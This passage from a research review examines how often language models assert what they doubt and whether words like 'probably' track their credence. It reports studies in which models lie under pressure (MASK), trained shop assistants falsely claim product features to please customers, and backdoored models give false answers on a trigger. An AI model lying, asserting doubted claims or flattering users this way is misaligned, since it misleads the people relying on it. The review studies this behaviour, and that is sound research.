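Consistency is also easier in some of these tasks than in others. Smolin and Wilder gave the model all the evidence about each case and had it reason before every answer. It could write down a risk of 12%, compare that with the 33.3% in the instructions and decline to screen the patient. A good match between belief and action may then show that the model reaches similar estimates each time and applies the rule correctly. A model answering a trivia question from memory may do neither. In the kidney disease task, the model also chooses between two ordinary courses of action, whereas abstaining from a trivia question goes against what Wang and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to answer.

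The studies also measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to every probability it reports. It would report 0.70 for a sentence it believes to degree 0.60, and 0.50 for the negation, which it believes to degree 0.40. The two reports would sum to 1.20, failing Freedman and Toni's test by 20 points. Smolin and Wilder's concordance scores would not suffer, because the reports would still rank sentences in the same order as the model's beliefs. The matched decisions would expose the error, because the model would switch at a reported probability of 0.43 instead of 0.33.

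Most of the favourable evidence concerns how elicited numbers rank sentences, but to identify assertions the model doubts, a researcher also needs the numbers to match its degrees of belief. If a model asserted a sentence it believed to degree 0.45 but reported a probability of 0.55, the researcher would not count that assertion as doubted.

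## How often do models assert sentences they give low credence?

To count low-credence assertions, a researcher can ask a model a question and record the sentence it asserts in reply. In a separate conversation, she elicits the model's credence in that sentence. She repeats this for many questions and counts the unhedged assertions to which the model gives a credence below one half.

The rate at which a model asserts sentences it gives low credence depends on whether it is measured per assertion or per question. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 800 without hedging, hedges on 120 and declines 80, and it gives 200 of the unhedged answers a credence below one half. Those 200 are 25% of its assertions but 20% of the questions. If the model then declined a random half of the questions it used to answer without hedging, the rate per question would fall to about 10%, while the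 rate per assertion would stay at about 25%.

### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth to steer people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true, while pretending to simply pass on information. For example, a car dealer may tell every customer that the engine is in good condition. He may be right about some of the cars, and may even believe what he says about them, but he would have said it anyway.

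To detect this kind of indifference, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, look at many statements together. For each one they record the model's credence p and whether the model claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average credence in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average credence in the others, σ is the standard deviation of all the credences, q is the share of statements the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between credences and claims. If a model claims only what it believes, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its claims are unrelated to its credences, r is 0 and the index is 1.

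If four sentences have credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, σ is about 0.304, and the index depends on which of the sentences the model asserts.

| Credences of the asserted sentences | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.55 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

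A model that asserts only the two sentences it thinks false gets the same index as one that asserts only the two it believes, though r has the opposite sign. This fits Frankfurt's distinction, since a consistent liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. The index is undefined for a model that asserts all four sentences, because there are no unasserted sentences for μ₀ to average, even though such a model seems as indifferent as a speaker can be.

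The index also doesn't measure how often a model asserts sentences it gives low credence. If a model has credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four sentences and asserts only those at 0.9 and 0.6, its index is 1, although it believes both. If its credences are instead 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and it asserts only the sentences at 0.4 and 0.3, its index is about 0.11, although it doubts both.

### A shop assistant trained to please

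Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated online shop. A model plays the shop's assistant, and a customer who can see only the prices of three products asks which of them have a certain feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave oven. The assistant has a list of the products' features. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the feature was listed as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product.

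They compared two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A separate model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had claimed the feature, denied it or left the matter open. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Feature on the assistant's list | Claimed it, before training | Claimed it, after training | Left it open, before training | Left it open, after training |
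|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. In the microwave scenario, the list didn't specify whether the cheapest oven had a quick-start button. Before training, Llama-3-8b told the customer this was unclear, but after training it stated that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

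These percentages compare the models' claims with the list, but a model could contradict the list because it had misread it. Liang and colleagues also asked the models whether they believed that the product had the feature, and used the probability of the reply as the credence. The index rose by 0.285 after training, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. The trained models claimed features more often, and the increase was largest where their credence was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting what they believed, rather than confused about the products.

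A weakness of the belief question is that it allowed only "yes" or "no", whereas the record of claims also allowed "uncertain". A model with no information about a feature still has to divide its probability between "yes" and "no", and could give 0.45 or 0.55 for reasons unrelated to the product. The results for absent features are better evidence of low-credence assertion, because the assistant's own list contained the correct answer.

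Liang and colleagues also report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on another set of scenarios, which would make both models almost wholly indifferent to truth. These figures are hard to rely on. The researchers scored claims by whether the assistant disclosed a product's flaw, so a high index could reflect silence rather than false assertion. They also kept only scenarios in which the flaw was real, so the models' credences may have varied too little to correlate with anything. Finally, the indices don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the formula.

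The shopping experiment shows that preference training can lead models to make many assertions they give low credence. Its two models were small and old by 2026, and their training rewarded customer satisfaction measured before the customer could find out whether the product had the feature. Its rates don't apply to assistants whose developers also reward accuracy.

### Recognizing an answer without producing it

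Models might also assert what they doubt when they have no reason to please anyone. A person who can't recall a name may still recognize it, and may reject a wrong name she has just said. Language models are likewise often better at judging answers than producing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how a gap arises between models' ability to verify an answer and their ability to produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact. During training, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The models learned to verify first, and for a time they verified answers well above chance while producing almost no correct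 ones. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer for each fact with a new one and continued training. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

A model that can verify a fact but not produce it may give a wrong answer and then reject that answer when checking it, in which case the answer would be a low-credence assertion. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for this, in which a model checks its own answers. But their experiments use correct answers and wrong ones that the researchers supplied, so they don't show how often models reject their own answers.

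Results for large commercial models suggest how often models might assert sentences they give low credence. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of scores that the researchers had altered by between one and ten points. If it gave 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, and judged them as accurately as it judged those scores, it would reject 54 of its own answers, 44 wrong and 10 right.

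The true figure is probably lower, because a model's own mistakes are answers it finds plausible. Kim and Kang found that models give their own wrong answers more credence than another model's. Some of the failures to produce a score may also have been refusals, in which the model asserts nothing.

Longer reasoning didn't close the gap between GPT 5.4's accuracy at answering questions and its accuracy at verifying answers. On stock-market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, it answered 45% of questions correctly at both low and medium reasoning effort, while its average verification accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%. The smallest version, GPT 5.4 Nano, refused most questions on the less well-documented subjects but never refused to verify an answer, even though its verdicts were no better than guesses. Because it gave a verdict every time, its verdicts are weak evidence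 of what it believes.

### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will contradict their beliefs when they have a reason to. Each of its 1,500 scenarios concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a human-written prompt pressures the model to say something false about it. Some prompts give the model facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something different, while others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

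A judge model records the reply's position on the proposition. The model under test then answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times, without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions that check the same belief. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent or the model lacks the knowledge. Otherwise, a program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure and counts a lie if they differ. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, counts as inaccurate but honest.

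The table gives results for some of the 32 models in the full list. The third column, calculated from the first two, gives lies as a share of cases where the model both had a belief and made a clear statement.

| Model | Lied | Was honest | Lies as a share of clear statements | Lied at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 82% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 72% | 67.4% |
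| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 55% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 56% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% | 42.1% |

In the remaining scenarios, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in similar shares of all scenarios, but Llama more often evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief. When Llama had a belief and made a clear statement about it, it lied 56% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude.

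Missing beliefs also complicate the comparison between large and small models. Models trained with more compute were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Small models, however, often have no consistent belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of scenarios, but was honest in only 13.9%. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, larger models still lied more, but the relationship was weaker.

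MASK records a belief as a definite answer instead of a credence. If a model consistently denies a sentence and then asserts it, its credence in the sentence is very probably below one half, so most lies in MASK should be low-credence assertions. But MASK misses milder cases of low-credence assertion. If a model names 1874 in 30% of its replies about the station and other years in the rest, MASK would record no belief about the date, so it could not classify an unhedged assertion of "1874" as a lie.

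Some of the lies may also not be the model's own assertions, because the prompts often give the model a role or ask it to write for another audience. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and role-play, but they built the intention to mislead into the scenarios rather than testing for it in each reply. As a check, they later asked GPT-4o whether what it had said was true, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. The automated scoring as a whole matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the prompt supplies the relevant facts, Ren and colleagues assume the model believes them and don't ask it.

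### How firmly would the model defend it?

A statement can sound firm even when the model gives it low credence. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each of their answers twice in the same reply. The belief rating is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and the commitment rating is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both use ten labelled categories, which convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

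The main comparison used Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 334 items from MASK and 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench, another test that gives models motives to mislead. A monitor model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer and a reference answer, then judged whether the tested model was trying to mislead someone. The monitor didn't see either rating. The table shows average ratings when the instructions only asked the tested model to reason its way to an answer.

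| Model and test | Flagged as deceptive | Belief, flagged answers | Commitment, flagged answers | Belief, other answers | Commitment, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MASK | 27% | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GLM, MASK | 22% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 47% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 57% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The models rated the deceptive answers as much less likely to be true than the others, but only a little harder to defend. Readers seem to respond to something that accompanies high commitment. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment.

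GLM's results on DeceptionBench suggest that a model can be deceptive without asserting something it gives low credence. GLM's average belief in the flagged answers was 0.58. Under the monitor's instructions, a reply is deceptive if it uses true statements to create a false impression, and a model can fully believe such statements. The DeceptionBench results are also harder to interpret than the MASK results because the reference is honest behaviour rather than a fact, and it isn't always clear what it would mean for a choice of behaviour to be factually correct. The averages for both benchmarks don't show what share of the flagged answers had a belief below one half.

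Part of the difference in belief also arises because the monitor looks for evidence of deliberate deception in the model's reasoning. If a model writes in its reasoning that its answer is false, the monitor is more likely to flag the answer, and the model is also more likely to give it a low rating for truth. The results therefore show that a model's ratings fit its reasoning, but not that the ratings uncover doubts the model hadn't already expressed.

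DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal. In deceptive answers its commitment was higher than its belief, and in other answers it was lower, though on DeceptionBench the gap for deceptive answers was only about 0.02. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced too few usable deceptive answers for a reliable comparison.

### Do the two questions measure the same thing?

All of this evidence compares what a model says in one setting with what it says in another. The second question could cause a mismatch even if the model did not doubt its first answer.

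A model may appear to doubt what it asserts because it tends to answer "false" whatever the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found this tendency in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 in everything it asserts, but its bias towards "false" lowers every reading by 0.20. All its assertions would then have a measured credence of 0.40 and count as doubted. Asking about each sentence's denial as well would expose the bias. The denial would get 0.20 instead of 0.40, so the two readings would add up to 0.60 instead of 1. Subtracting the denial's reading from 1 gives 0.80, and averaging that with 0.40 gives the correct credence of 0.60.

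Davidson and colleagues used a similar control in their tests with invented facts, asking both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. Their results for large models point to the opposite bias. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of correct statements across the three subjects but rejected only 64% of incorrect ones. This bias makes a researcher more likely to miss low-credence assertions than to overcount them.

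A general bias towards "false" doesn't explain the other results well either. It would also have lowered Asad and colleagues' ratings for honest answers, which averaged 0.71 or more. In the shopping experiment, subtracting a constant from every credence would leave the correlation, and so the index, unchanged. A bias could explain the rise in the index only if training had changed the bias by different amounts for different products.

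A more serious worry is that a pressure prompt might persuade a model that the false claim is true. A neutral question asked in a separate context would then not measure what the model believed when it made the statement. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that cited new evidence for the false claim. Asking in the original context has a different problem, because a model instructed to mislead might also give misleading ratings.

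Asad and colleagues addressed both problems by measuring belief twice. They collected a rating alongside each answer, then showed the model only the question and answer in a fresh conversation and asked again how likely the answer was to be correct. Qwen's average rating on MASK was 0.16 for the deceptive answers and 0.77 for the others. The corresponding P(True) averages were 0.23 and 0.82. GLM's ratings on DeceptionBench were closer together, at 0.56 and 0.81. For both models, the fresh ratings of deceptive answers were within about 0.1 of the originals, so neither the pressure nor its removal can explain most of the difference.

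To check whether the low ratings were a reaction to false sentences in general, Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, a version of Gemma reported an average belief of 0.84 in its false answers, and a version of Qwen reported 0.87. Models therefore don't automatically give false sentences low ratings. But the result also shows a limitation of the protocol. If training can make a model report belief in false answers, the protocol will class those answers as honest mistakes, regardless of what else is happening inside the model.

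Random variation in credence readings can also make a model appear to assert sentences it gives low credence. Suppose a model's credence in each of its assertions is 0.60, and single readings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the readings are normally distributed, about 25% of them will fall below one half by chance. Averaging nine independent readings per assertion reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and the share below one half to about 2%.

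Ren and colleagues' consistency checks serve a similar purpose. If a model answered the five questions about a yes-or-no proposition by tossing a coin, all five answers would agree only about 6% of the time, so random answers can't account for lie rates of 27% to 63%. The ten repeated attempts help test whether the statements themselves were random. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of scenarios on a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 44.5% chance of producing a lie, the model would have lied at least once in ten attempts in 99.7% of scenarios. The actual figure was 63.0%, so its lies were concentrated in particular scenarios, although chance still decided some cases.

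None of the four studies combines all these controls. The best-supported finding is that some models, under pressure, assert sentences they consistently deny in neutral conversations. This finding holds across repeated questions and fresh contexts. The evidence is weaker for ordinary factual questions, where a model can give its best guess and also judge that guess probably wrong, without any measurement error. Stating the guess without a hedge is still a low-credence assertion, but it involves no attempt to mislead.

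### Rates for current models

These rates can't be used to estimate how often a current assistant asserts what it doubts. Ren and colleagues wrote their scenarios to tempt models into lying, and they selected prompts partly for drawing deceptive responses. A lie rate of 45% on such prompts is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence about everyday conversations. The newest models in their results, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

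The results for newer models come from different tests. With neutral instructions, Asad and colleagues' monitor flagged DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 31% of MASK items and 5% of DeceptionBench scenarios, compared with 64% and 55% for the older DeepSeek-R1. The newer model misled less often by this measure, but the percentages depend heavily on the method. Ren and colleagues' own method gave DeepSeek-R1 a lie rate of 42.9%, on a larger set of items and with different instructions. When Asad and colleagues had three other models judge a sample of the same replies, their verdicts matched the monitor's on only 70% to 82% of the sample.

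The most recent evidence on questions asked without any pressure, Davidson and colleagues' work on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, suggests that the rate depends strongly on how obscure the questions are. Both models were more than 90% accurate on stock-market closing values, which are widely reported, so they probably gave few answers that they would reject on inspection. GPT 5.4 could often recognize a correct answer about old basketball scores that it couldn't produce. A rate measured on 2013 basketball scores would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for everyday questions to an assistant.

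## Do words like "probably" and "certainly" track credence?

A model can hedge to avoid asserting something in which it has low credence. If its credence that the station opened in 1874 is 0.30, "The station may have opened in 1874" conveys its doubt, but "The station probably opened in 1874" overstates its credence, because people typically take "probably" to mean a chance of about 70%. Counting hedges would not distinguish these sentences, since both contain one. Researchers have to measure how sure the wording sounds and compare that with the model's credence.

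### Scoring the wording

Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed the usual score in 2024. A researcher divides an answer into its n assertions and gives each assertion a two numbers between 0 and 1. D(a) is its decisiveness, meaning how sure it sounds, and C(a) is the model's credence in it. The faithfulness of the answer is

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

A second language model rates decisiveness and is given example sentences with ratings based on how people read them. The credence in an answer a, written C(a), is usually the share of 10 or 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict a.

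Suppose the answer is "The station opened in 1874 and probably had two platforms." The first assertion has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1. The judge rates the second 0.70. Of ten new answers, seven give another year and two give another number of platforms, so the credences are 0.30 and 0.80. The gaps between decisiveness and credence are 0.70 and 0.10, and F is 1 minus their average, or 1 − 0.80/2 = 0.60. If the model had called the date "somewhat doubtful" and the judge had rated that 0.35, F would have been 0.925.

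A plain average of F over many answers would give a high score to a model that is sure of nearly everything and always sounds sure. Yona and colleagues therefore grouped answers into ten bands by credence and gave each band equal weight. With this weighting, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yona and colleagues' 2024 study found that even strong commercial models sounded confident when their sampled answers disagreed.

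Wording unrelated to credence can score more than 0.5, the score Eikema and colleagues assign to all such wording. A model that said every answer had an even chance of being right would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from credences spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some later studies average only over the range of credences a model has. For answers with a single assertion, always using one hedge that matches the middle of that range would then score at least 0.75. A score of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its credence.

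### Assertive explanations

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, described the same mismatch using different measures. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and stated how uncertain it was. The researchers had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained GPT-4o on these ratings to score the explanations. The rank correlation between GPT-4's stated certainty and the assertiveness of its explanations was only 0.3.

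They then asked 467 people in the United States to rate four explanations each. These ratings correlated at 0.59 with the automated ones but at only 0.15 with GPT-4's certainty. The second figure understates how closely GPT-4's wording tracks its certainty. For the survey, the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of every explanation, so much of the variation in wording had nothing to do with GPT-4's certainty. The correlation of 0.3, which comes from unaltered explanations, is better evidence.

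### Hesitation in written reasoning

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied the score to each step of models' written reasoning. They tested seven open models, including two ordinary chat models for comparison, on mathematics, science and law problems, multi-step puzzles, and expert questions from HLE. Their judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for short hedged sentences and 0.63 for longer texts.

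They estimated credence in three ways. The first combined token probabilities with the model's internal activations. The second measured how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens over the alternatives. For the third, the model continued ten times from the same point in its reasoning, and a judge counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. The third estimate, like the token probability of an answer at the end of a chain of reasoning, is a credence given the reasoning so far.

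An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66 for faithfulness under the three methods, and QwQ-32B averaged 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67. These scores depend partly on arbitrary choices. The next-token measure has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would have made every uncapped credence a fifth lower.

Rank correlations avoid that problem, but they differ sharply between the two measures. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the next-token measure and at 0.10 with the sampling measure. The higher figure may partly reflect wording, since the next-token measure depends on how predictable the text is.

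The clearest result concerns training. Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning. These are the averages on graduate-level science questions, using the estimate based on activations:

| Model | Decisiveness | Credence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
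| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded much more hesitant, although their measured credence rose slightly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the caution is a matter of style. That is plausible, but they rated each step as a whole instead of picking out its assertions. One example in the judge's instructions gives a pair of questions a decisiveness of 0.011. A step such as "Wait, should I check the second case?" would presumably also get a low rating, but it asserts nothing, so it can't misreport a credence. The study also doesn't show how well the models hedge their final answers, which most users rely on.

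### Does "likely" keep its meaning?

A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. If its "perhaps" always went with a credence of about 0.80, a regular user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge according to their uncertainty, using at most one hedge per sentence, and estimated credence from 20 further answers. For each hedge, they averaged the model's credence over all the sentences containing it.

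These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B. SimpleQA and PopQA contain hard factual questions, in HaluEval the model judges whether a reply contains a fabrication, and SciQ contains school-level science questions.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
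| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" went with a much higher credence on SciQ than "probably" did on SimpleQA, so a reader who trusted the words would rank those two sets of answers in the wrong order. No rule that reserves a higher band of credences for "probably" than for "possibly" can produce the whole table. "Likely" went with a credence of 0.57 on one set of questions and 0.96 on another, but its meaning may not have changed. A model that wrote "likely" for any credence above one half would have a higher average on easy questions, where most of its credences are high.

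The instructions may have made this worse. When told to hedge, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although none of its sampled answers disagreed. SciQ is also multiple-choice, so sampled answers have fewer ways to differ.

Liu and Cohan measured how well the average credence for a hedge, such as "probably", predicts a model's credence in new sentences containing that hedge. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the dataset used to compute the average, and 0.26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12, but its average credence varied little from one hedge to another.

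Most of the models distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between one hedge and another. When the absence of a hedge counted as a marker, Qwen3-32B's rankings of the markers correlated at 0.88 between pairs of datasets, and GPT-5's at 0.83. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.33. Most of the models showed a similar fall.

Smaller models may not have fully learned how to use such words. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) gave eight open models short stories in which, for example, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others, so the task requires no knowledge of the world. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right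 word 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while those with 70 or 72 billion did so 80% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was higher when "has to" was correct, so the models more often erred by sounding too sure.

### Prompting and training for faithful wording

Asking a model to express uncertainty improves its faithfulness only a little. In Eikema and colleagues' tests, doing so raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.58. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a more elaborate prompt, which includes a statement that the model is good at sensing its own confidence. This prompt makes chat models somewhat more faithful, but Gani and colleagues found that it barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models, even though it made their answers more accurate.

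Training has achieved more. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how much the samples agreed with each answer. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for a credence between 0.55 and 0.70, and trained the model on the hedged answers. The method needs no correct answers because it is meant to change only how the model reports its beliefs. OLMo2 13B's faithfulness rose to 0.78 on PopQA, 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. The last two sets were not used in the training, though they also consist of short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

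Some of the trained model's answers are strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model answered Bruce Beresford without hedging, while the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. On PopQA, the trained model described 54% of its own answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Those words may match its credences, but a user who asks for a director's name gains little from being given one and told it is unlikely to be right. Abstaining would often be more useful, but the faithfulness score gives no credit for it.

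A later method copes better with new topics. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to put a number after each sentence and rewarded them when it matched the credence estimated by sampling. The model also predicted what share of its numbers would match. If an answer's numbers were more faithful than average, training multiplied the resulting reward signal by 1 + Z, where

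Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicted 0.90 when the actual share was 0.60 would have a Z of 0.91, while a perfect prediction would give 1. Afterwards, a separate model rewrote the answers, replacing the numbers with hedges. Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA alone, and testing covered ten datasets, including mathematics and science. The average scores were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
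|---|---|---|
| No special prompt or training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewards without the factor Z, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rewards with the factor Z, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Rewards with the factor Z, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The new method improved scores on all ten datasets, and none was below 0.80. Eikema and colleagues' method did less well over this wider range of datasets and cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%. A model that always uses the same hedge can score 0.75, so a score of 0.82 would not be conclusive alone. But Liu and colleagues found that the trained models were about equally faithful at high and low credences, which a fixed hedge could not achieve.

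A second model adds the hedges, so the result shows that a system can produce faithful wording, not that the first model has learned to choose the right words. Training can also raise the score by changing the credences instead of the reports. A model that learned to give the same answer to a question every time would have a sampled credence of 1 in all its answers, and could get a perfect score by stating them without hedging. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues also rewarded accuracy and calibration, and both improved on average for the two models in the table.

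### One hedge, many readers

Even a perfect score would leave a difficulty, because decisiveness ratings follow a typical reader and actual readers differ. Liu and Cohan reproduce figures from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the probabilities that people attach to common phrases:

| Phrase | Median reading | Range of the middle half of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
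| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 in a date and writes "We believe the station opened in 1874." The median reader takes "we believe" to mean 0.75, so by that measure the hedge is accurate. But a quarter of readers take it to mean 0.85 or more. Suppose one of them is an editor who prints a date only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. She would print this one, but she would have left it out if she had known the model's credence.

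*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing a hedge by the whole spread of readers' interpretations instead of their average, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses this approach to rewrite answers to match a confidence estimate. This helps a developer avoid phrases that readers interpret differently, such as "we believe". The editor still can't tell which interpretation was intended, a problem that giving a number would solve. Eikema and colleagues found that numbers were no harder for a model to learn than words. A version of their model that predicted a number scored 0.81 on PopQA, while the version that used words scored 0.78.

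They also trained a version with a different vocabulary, which scored 0.80. At a credence of 0.60, the first vocabulary gives "likely" and the second "reasonably possible". Both count as faithful, because the researchers gave the judge the matching list of hedges each time. A user who sees only the answers would probably think the first model is more confident than the second.

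## Why would a model assert what it doubts?

A model that doubts a date could hedge it, name a decade instead of a year, or admit that it doesn't know. It might still state the date flatly because of how developers train and grade models, or because of what a user requests or the instructions require in a particular conversation. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### The best answer can be improbable

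Suppose a model gives 1874 a credence of 0.25 as the year the station opened, and gives fifteen other years 0.05 each. The odds against 1874 are three to one, but it is still five times as likely as any other year. If someone insists on a year, 1874 is the sensible answer. With well-calibrated credences, it has a 25% chance of being right. Drawing a year at random in proportion to the credences would be right only 10% of the time:

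0.25² + 15 × 0.05² = 0.10

A model can therefore assert something it considers probably false just by choosing the answer it finds most likely. This requires at least three possible answers, because the more likely answer to a yes-or-no question has a credence of at least one half. So choosing the most likely answer doesn't explain why models in the MASK tests asserted yes-or-no propositions that they denied in neutral conversations.

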